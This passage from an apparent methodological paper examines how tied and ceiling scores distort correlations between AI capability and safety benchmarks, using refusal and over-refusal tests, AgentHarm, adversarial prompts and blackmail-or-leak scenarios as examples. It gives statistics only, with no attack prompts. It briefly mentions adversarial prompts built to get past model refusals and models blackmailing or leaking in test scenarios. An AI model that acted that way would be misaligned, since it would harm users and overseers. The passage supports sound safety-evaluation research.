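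Desai and colleagues also ran a check that uses answers to individual questions instead of ranks. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gives each AI model one ability for both benchmarks with one that gives it a separate ability for each. They measured how well each statistical model predicted answers not used to fit it, using AUC, the chance that the prediction is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. For pairs of benchmarks on the same concept, separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 for capability and 0.032 for safety. If the AI models passed nearly everything, a second ability could improve the predictions very little, so a ceiling should shrink this gain. The larger gain for safety is evidence that safety benchmarks on the same concept measure different things.

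Scoring methods explain some of the disagreement. In a regression on the similarity of the rankings, the coefficient was 0.53 for sharing a language model as judge and −0.06 for sharing a concept.

Ties could affect one published result because it rests on a small difference. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, which suggests that some of them partly measure capability. But the average correlations differ by only 0.04. A comparison between safety and capability usually involves one crowded benchmark, while a comparison between two safety benchmarks involves two. If the hidden correlation were 0.40 in both cases and every safety benchmark were as crowded as the rule permits, the recorded correlations would be 0.38 and 0.35, so ties alone would produce about half of the difference.

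Ties don't undermine the results for individual benchmarks in the same way. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates 0.15 more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ceilings of this size can't produce a difference that large.

### Refusal and over-refusal

In the study of 53 models, the clearest relation between two safety concepts is the negative one between refusal and over-refusal, whose benchmarks have an average correlation of −0.42. Models score well on refusal benchmarks by turning down harmful requests, and on over-refusal benchmarks by answering harmless requests that look suspicious. Giving each model a separate ability for each concept improves question-level prediction more for this pair than for any other (an AUC gain of 0.062). Ceiling effects would have weakened the correlation, so the conflict may be somewhat stronger than measured.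 Using a different language model as judge gave a similar correlation of −0.48.

The split by release date is harder to interpret. The correlation is −0.51 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among the 26 newer ones. It may be weaker because developers have learned to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. But saturation would also weaken it, and the exclusion rule doesn't rule that out because it used all 53 models together. A benchmark could pass even if all 26 newer models had perfect scores.

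For ties alone to weaken the correlation from −0.51 to −0.30, about 23 of the 26 newer models would have to tie on one of the two scores, or about 19 on both. That many ties seems unlikely in an average over several benchmarks, some of which use adversarial prompts. Fewer ties could still explain part of the change.

The same doubt applies to the gap between capability and safety benchmarks, which grows from 0.21 in the older group to 0.38 in the newer one. Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that old, weak models don't drive their findings. They are right, but part of the growth could come from safety benchmarks saturating faster than capability benchmarks. They released every model's answers, so anyone can count the ties in each group.

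### One adversarial prompt against three

The audit by Wang and colleagues comes closest to an experiment on ceilings. One of the four benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives a model 44 harmful multi-step tasks. Its safety score is one minus the average share of each task that the model completes. Wang and colleagues compared this score with results from a separate test, in which they placed harmful requests inside adversarial prompts meant to get past a model's refusals.

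With a single adversarial prompt, 11 of the 22 models refused every request and so tied at the ceiling. Wang and colleagues then averaged the results over three prompts, which left no model at the ceiling. The correlation with AgentHarm, adjusted for capability, rose from 0.50 to 0.72. This increase may not be entirely due to removing the ceiling.

The attenuation rule suggests a much smaller drop. With 11 of 22 models tied, the maximum rho is 0.94, so losing the order among the tied models would by itself lower 0.72 only to about 0.67. The adjusted correlation uses just 19 models, and the audit doesn't report how many of those were at the ceiling. Since only three models dropped out, the number must be between 8 and 11, which would lower the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.69.

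The adjustment for capability complicates this estimate. Wang and colleagues measured capability by the average of two standardised test scores, one for MMLU (general knowledge) and one for GPQA (graduate-level science). They then calculated the partial correlation in three steps:

1. Convert AgentHarm safety, the adversarial test and capability to midranks.
2. Predict each safety midrank from the capability rank with a straight line, and keep the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted values.
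3. Compute rho between the two sets of residuals, which means ranking them again.

The last two steps break the ties. All the models at the ceiling have the same midrank, but they differ in capability, so the line predicts a different value for each and leaves a different residual. Ranking the residuals then turns even tiny differences into full ranks. The tied models end up ordered by capability, in ascending or descending order depending on the sign of the line's slope.

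This order is about as uninformative as a random one, because the adjustment has already removed the linear effect of capability from the AgentHarm ranks. The correlation is therefore multiplied by the maximum rho twice, as it is when ties are broken at random. With 8 to 11 of the 19 models tied, a correlation of 0.72 would fall to between 0.58 and 0.67. The older convention of taking the Pearson correlation of the residuals avoids the second ranking. Wang and colleagues tried it for the three-prompt average on a common set of 18 models and got 0.74 instead of 0.75, but they don't report it for the single prompt, where it would matter more.

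On any of these assumptions, the order lost to ties explains less than two-thirds of the rise, and perhaps only a seventh. Most of the rest must come from other changes. Averaging also reordered the models below the ceiling and tripled the number of answers per score, which reduces noise.

Taken separately, the three prompts give adjusted correlations of 0.44, 0.70 and 0.62. The first prompt had earlier given 0.50. The second reaches 0.70 without any averaging. It is unclear whether the second prompt has fewer models at the ceiling or just better matches what AgentHarm measures, because the audit gives no ceiling count for the other two prompts.

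Using the single prompt would probably not have changed the conclusion much. Wang and colleagues compare three safety benchmarks with three outside measures, and the link between AgentHarm and the adversarial test is the strongest of the nine adjusted correlations. The next strongest is 0.37, so the single prompt's 0.50 would still have ranked first. Resampling the developers gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 around 0.72, which easily includes 0.50. Both tests also measure whether models go along with harmful requests, so a link between them is unsurprising, as Wang and colleagues note.

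Scores are also close together on a test in the audit that received less attention. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with these refusal rates is only 0.24, although both measure refusal of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues warn that the XSTest scores vary too little to be informative. Without a tie count, nobody can say how much of the weak correlation comes from scores being near the 100% ceiling, so the 0.24 alone doesn't show that refusing in conversation has little to do with refusing as an agent.

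Other choices in the audit affected the correlations more than ties did. One of its benchmarks, R-Judge, tests how well models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU is 0.76 if the score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The correlation is only 0.16 if the score is the share of harmless records that a model correctly identifies.

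The correlations also changed with the set of models. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios went from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. For the three-prompt adversarial test, the correlation with capability went from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. Both changes are uncertain enough that either could be zero, but replacing midranks with another treatment of ties would not move the three-prompt result that far, because no model in the original set is at the test's ceiling.

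### Adding a ceiling to published scores

No one appears to have published a study that recomputes capability–safety correlations under several treatments of ties. The closest study, *Street-Level AI* (2025), compares language models with existing assessment tools at ranking households, many of which have the same score. It broke the ties at random ten times for each tool and found that any two of the resulting rankings had a rho above 0.98. It concluded that random tie-breaking hardly affected the overall order.

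This check is easy to repeat. The average rho between two random tie-breaks is the square of the maximum attainable rho. If there is one large tied group, an average above 0.98 means that the group contains at most about 27% of the items. On a saturated benchmark, the average would be about 0.88 with half the models at the ceiling and about 0.49 with 80% there.

The correlation can also be recalculated from the audit's published scores, which include AgentHarm safety and GPQA accuracy for 18 models, or 153 pairs. Only two pairs tie on AgentHarm, both because of rounding or very similar scores, and none tie on GPQA. There are 83 concordant and 68 discordant pairs. Rho is 0.11, and tau-a, tau-b and gamma are all 0.10, so the treatment of ties makes no difference on this test.

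If AgentHarm had been easier, so that every model with a score of at least 0.60 had reached the ceiling, ten of the 18 models would tie. If only those with a score of at least 0.75 had reached it, six would tie.

| AgentHarm scores | tau-a | tau-b | gamma | rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ceiling at 0.75 (six models tied) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Ceiling at 0.60 (ten models tied) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

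The ceiling makes the link between capability and safety look stronger under every coefficient, which is the opposite of what the attenuation rule predicts. Among the ten models with safety scores of at least 0.60, the more capable ones tend to be less safe, with 33 discordant pairs and only 11 concordant ones. The ceiling ties these models and so hides that pattern. Dividing rho by its maximum would overstate the link further, raising 0.34 to 0.38. The bounds on tau that allow for any order among the tied models would still be correct, since they run from −0.06 to 0.54 and include the real value of 0.10.

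A plausible cause of the reversal is that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can get a high safety score by being bad at the task. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest safety score and the second-lowest GPQA accuracy of the 18 models.

Eighteen models are too few to show that such reversals are common, and the cut-offs here are artificial. But the scores are real, and they violate the assumption behind most corrections for ties, that models at the ceiling follow the same pattern as the rest. Ties could therefore have made the low correlations in *Safetywashing* either understate or overstate the link with capability. Counting the models at the ceiling would show how large either error could be, but not which one occurred.

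## Significance tests and confidence intervals with few models and many ties

A capabilities correlation usually rests on 10 to 50 models, so chance can move it further than any choice about how to handle ties. Ronald Fisher's method gives a rough 95% confidence interval by converting the correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3) for n models, and converting both ends back. For a rho of 0.50 without ties, the interval is about −0.19 to 0.86 with 10 models, 0.14 to 0.74 with 26, and 0.26 to 0.68 with 50. With 26 models, as in *Safetywashing*, a correlation of 0.50 could therefore reflect a very weak link or one as strong as that between two typical capability benchmarks.

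### Null variances and the chance of a three-way tie

A significance test computes a p-value, which is how often unrelated scores would give a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed. If the scores are unrelated and none tie, all orders of the n models are equally likely, and P − Q (concordant minus discordant pairs) has a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. The usual tests of tau use this variance. When only safety scores tie, each group of t tied models lowers the variance by t(t − 1)(2t + 5)/18.

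In the ten-model example with eight perfect safety scores, the variance of P − Q falls from 125 to 59.7. P − Q is 17, or 2.2 standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. A researcher who overlooks the ties gets a different p-value for each coefficient.

| Coefficient | Value | p-value if ties are ignored | p-value allowing for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
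| tau-b | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| gamma | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.03 |

The last column has only one value because the three coefficients share a numerator, and the ties fix their denominators.

Pohle and colleagues derive large-sample variances for all the common coefficients. Wassily Hoeffding had guessed in 1948 that these variances would depend on ties. Let s₂ be the chance that two randomly chosen models tie on safety, and s₃ the chance that three do. The table gives each coefficient's variance multiplied by n, the number of models, when capability and safety are unrelated and only safety scores tie. The last column gives the actual false-positive rate of a test that is meant to have a 5% rate but uses the no-ties variance.

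| Coefficient | n × variance | With 80% of models at the ceiling | False positives if ties are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | (4/9)(1 − s₃) | 0.22 | 0.5% |
| tau-b | (4/9)(1 − s₃)/(1 − s₂) | 0.60 | 9% |
| gamma | (4/9)(1 − s₃)/(1 − s₂)² | 1.67 | 31% |
| midrank rho | 1 | 1 | 5% |

If capability scores tie too, each formula except rho's gains a matching factor for capability. The chance of a three-way tie matters because it determines how much ties reduce the spread of the midranks. This effect cancels in rho, which divides by that spread, but not in tau-b or gamma, which divide by numbers of untied pairs.

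Pohle and colleagues tested these formulas on simulated counts, with 1,000 samples for each setting. With 50 observations and a target false positive rate of 10%, the actual rates were about 12% for tau-a, 11% to 12% for tau-b and rho, and 10% for gamma. The 90% confidence intervals, which use a separate variance estimate, contained the true value 83% to 89% of the time. Coverage was lowest for strong correlations, where Fisher's transformation improved it more for gamma than for rho.

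These results are encouraging, but the smallest sample tested was 50, and most capabilities correlations use fewer models. The ties were also milder than on a saturated benchmark. In one setting, where the counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, three randomly chosen observations all tie about 11% of the time, compared with 51% when 80% of models are at a ceiling.

### Shuffling the scores

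A permutation test avoids large-sample formulas. The researcher keeps the capability scores fixed, shuffles the safety scores among the models and recomputes the correlation. Repeating this for every possible shuffle, or a large random sample of them, shows what correlations to expect from unrelated scores with the same ties.

In the ten-model example, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two imperfect scores. One gives a P − Q of 17 and another gives −17, so the p-value is 2/90 = 0.022. Tau-a, tau-b and gamma again share this p-value, so choosing among them doesn't affect whether there is evidence of any link in these recorded scores. The choice of coefficient may matter little even when both variables have ties. In the rainforest data, the p-values for all the rank correlations lie between 0.024 and 0.035.

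Ties at the maximum score limit how small the p-value can be. If all but one of n models score the maximum, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/n, so a test with fewer than 40 models cannot reach 0.05. For the four models in Anthropic's election test, the p-value is 0.5.

The permutation test can be used with small samples and non-normal scores, whatever a tie means. It assumes that, if capability and safety are unrelated, every assignment of the safety scores to the models is equally likely. Models from the same developer can violate this assumption. The test gives no confidence interval, and a high p-value doesn't show that the hidden correlation is zero.

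Ties make a real link harder to detect. Across all shuffles, midrank rho has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√(n − 1), however many models tie. But under the attenuation rule, rho shrinks to 70% of its hidden value when 80% of models are at the ceiling, so detecting the same link takes about twice as many models. By Fisher's approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a hidden rho of 0.40 takes about 47 models without ties and 98 with that many ties. Wang and colleagues calculate that 18 models give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.62. With 80% of those models at the ceiling, the hidden correlation would have to be about 0.89 for the same chance of detection.

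### Artificial ties in a bootstrap

Researchers often use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval. From the set of n models, they draw n at random with replacement and compute the correlation. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Some models appear more than once in a bootstrap resample, and a model always ties with its own copy on both benchmarks. On average, these artificial ties make up 1/n of the pairs and shrink tau-a by the same fraction, which is 10% with ten models and 4% with 26. If two benchmarks without ties rank ten models identically, tau-a is 1, but its average over the resamples is 0.90. The 95% interval doesn't include 1, because a resample contains all ten models only 0.04% of the time.

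Tau-b avoids this shift because it leaves out pairs tied on both benchmarks. But an artificial tie can still replace a real tie. Suppose models A, B, C and D have capability scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and safety scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3, where 3 is the highest possible safety score.

| Models drawn | Concordant pairs | Pairs untied on capability | Pairs untied on safety | tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
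| A, B, C, D (the data) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.91 |
| A, B, C, C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A, A, C, D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.89 |
| A, C, C, D | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.77 |

In the second row, a copy of C replaces D. The tie between C and D lowered tau-b because those models differ in capability, but the tie between C and its copy doesn't lower it. Of the 256 equally likely draws, 142 give a tau-b of 1, and 18 leave it undefined because all the drawn models have the same safety score.

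Undefined results also occur in larger sets. With eight of ten models at the ceiling, 11% of bootstrap resamples contain only perfect scorers. Gamma is undefined in these resamples and 1 in nearly all the others, so its bootstrap interval has no width. A permutation test is more informative here. When bootstrapping tau-a, a researcher can leave out pairs made of two copies of the same model.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. It tested how well 24 models forecast events in simulated worlds and compared the results with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's correlation with the combined forecasting score is 0.86, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.69 to 0.93. For its comparison with other forecasting benchmarks, the paper reports keeping ties and omitting undefined resamples. These choices matter little for forecasting errors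 measured to several decimals, which rarely tie. But on a saturated benchmark, omitting undefined resamples removes exactly the cases in which the data can't rank the models.

### From seven models to eighteen

Wang and colleagues encountered the small-sample problem in their audit. With seven models, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 with R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records a model correctly identifies. They initially interpreted this as a trade-off between blocking harm and treating harmless behaviour correctly, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

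They then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. This is about what chance would produce, since two unrelated rankings of seven models without ties have an absolute rho of at least 0.5 27% of the time and at least 0.64 14% of the time. Ties played almost no part in the reversal, because the published scores of the 18 models contain very few.

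The choice of models can change how well benchmarks agree. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 50 benchmarks with results up to January 2024. Kendall's tau between LMSys Arena, which ranks chatbots by human votes, and MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models chosen. Agreement was lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among randomly chosen ones, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models.

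Perlitz and colleagues recommend choosing at least ten models at random from the full range of quality and reporting separate results for narrower ranges. Ten is still a small sample, since two unrelated rankings of ten models have a rho of at least 0.5 in absolute value about 14% of the time.

### Models from the same developer

Ordinary resampling treats every model as independent. Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so six of them may provide much less information than six from different developers. In the ten-model example, if one developer made the eight perfect scorers and another made the two weaker models, the p-value of 0.022 would mostly reflect a difference between the two developers.

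The audit found large differences between developers. Among 33 models from seven developers, the developer accounted for 57% of the variation in resistance to adversarial prompts and 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, after adjusting for capability and the number of groups. The correlation between capability and resistance to adversarial prompts was 0.64 to 0.80 within Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen, but −0.40 within Google, Meta and Mistral. Each of these developers had only four to eight models, so the individual correlations are very noisy.

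Resampling by developer allows for this dependence. The researcher draws whole developers at random, with replacement, and includes all of each one's models. For the adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the adversarial test, this gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. A permutation test that treats the models as independent gives a p-value of 0.0005, which makes the evidence look much stronger than the interval does. Two models lack AgentHarm scores, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would have been −0.22 to 0.90.

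Wang and colleagues also removed one developer at a time, and the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, which was 0.02 with all developers included, ranged from −0.22 to 0.39. Eight developers are too few for a precise interval, and Wang and colleagues call theirs descriptive. Still, a wide interval represents the uncertainty better than a narrow one computed as if related models were independent. Resampling by developer is impossible for Anthropic's election test because all the tested models come from one company.

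### Models, questions and runs

A correlation could change if a researcher picked different models, asked different questions or reran the same test. Each source of uncertainty needs its own kind of resampling.

In the audit, the choice of models mattered much more than the choice of questions. When Wang and colleagues resampled the questions on R-Judge and AgentHarm, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the originals. They ran each model only once per benchmark, so their intervals don't cover variation between runs.

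Lee and colleagues also report different kinds of uncertainty separately. On forecasts of an epidemic under vaccination, the correlation with the capabilities index was 0.67, and resampling the models gave an interval of 0.34 to 0.85. In an earlier version of the test, the correlation was 0.73, and resampling only the models' answers gave a much narrower interval of 0.62 to 0.82. On a city simulation, 11 versions of the prompt and setup gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.86, and individual models moved by up to 13 places in the ranking.

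Resampling questions or runs misses the uncertainty in the scores of models tied at the ceiling. If a model passed all 300 prompts, every resample of those prompts also gives it 100%, even though its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Resampling repeated runs has the same problem if the model never fails. Resampling the models changes how many are at the ceiling, but it treats each recorded score as exact.

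In the election test, about 37% of resamples of the prompts miss the single failure, so all four models tie and tau-b is undefined. Every other resample gives a tau-b of −0.71. A researcher who discards the undefined results therefore gets a misleading interval from −0.71 to −0.71.

One remedy is to draw a plausible failure rate for each model instead of resampling its answers. For a model with 300 passes and no failures, for instance, most draws would lie between 0% and 1%. But independent draws break ties at random, so tau-b would average about the same as tau-a. A researcher who does this should also report the tie-corrected value for the recorded scores.

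### What to report

A paper should report the number of models and developers, the size of each tied group on both benchmarks, the exact coefficient, its interval, and what the researcher resampled to get that interval. It should also report the share of resamples that were undefined, if there were any. The audit's published AgentHarm and GPQA scores provide an example.

| Item | AgentHarm safety and GPQA accuracy |
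|---|---|
| Models | 18, from eight developers (six of the models are OpenAI's) |
| Ties | two tied pairs on AgentHarm, neither at the ceiling; none on GPQA |
| Untied pairs | 151 of 153 (83 concordant, 68 discordant) |
| Coefficient | tau-b = 0.10 |
| 95% interval | about −0.24 to 0.44, using the tie-corrected null variance |
| Resampling unit | none; the formula treats the 18 models as independent |

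If many models score at a benchmark's ceiling, a paper should also give the bounds on the hidden tau, because a confidence interval for the recorded correlation doesn't account for the unknown order of the tied models. Publishing every model's scores lets readers check the tie counts and resample by developer.
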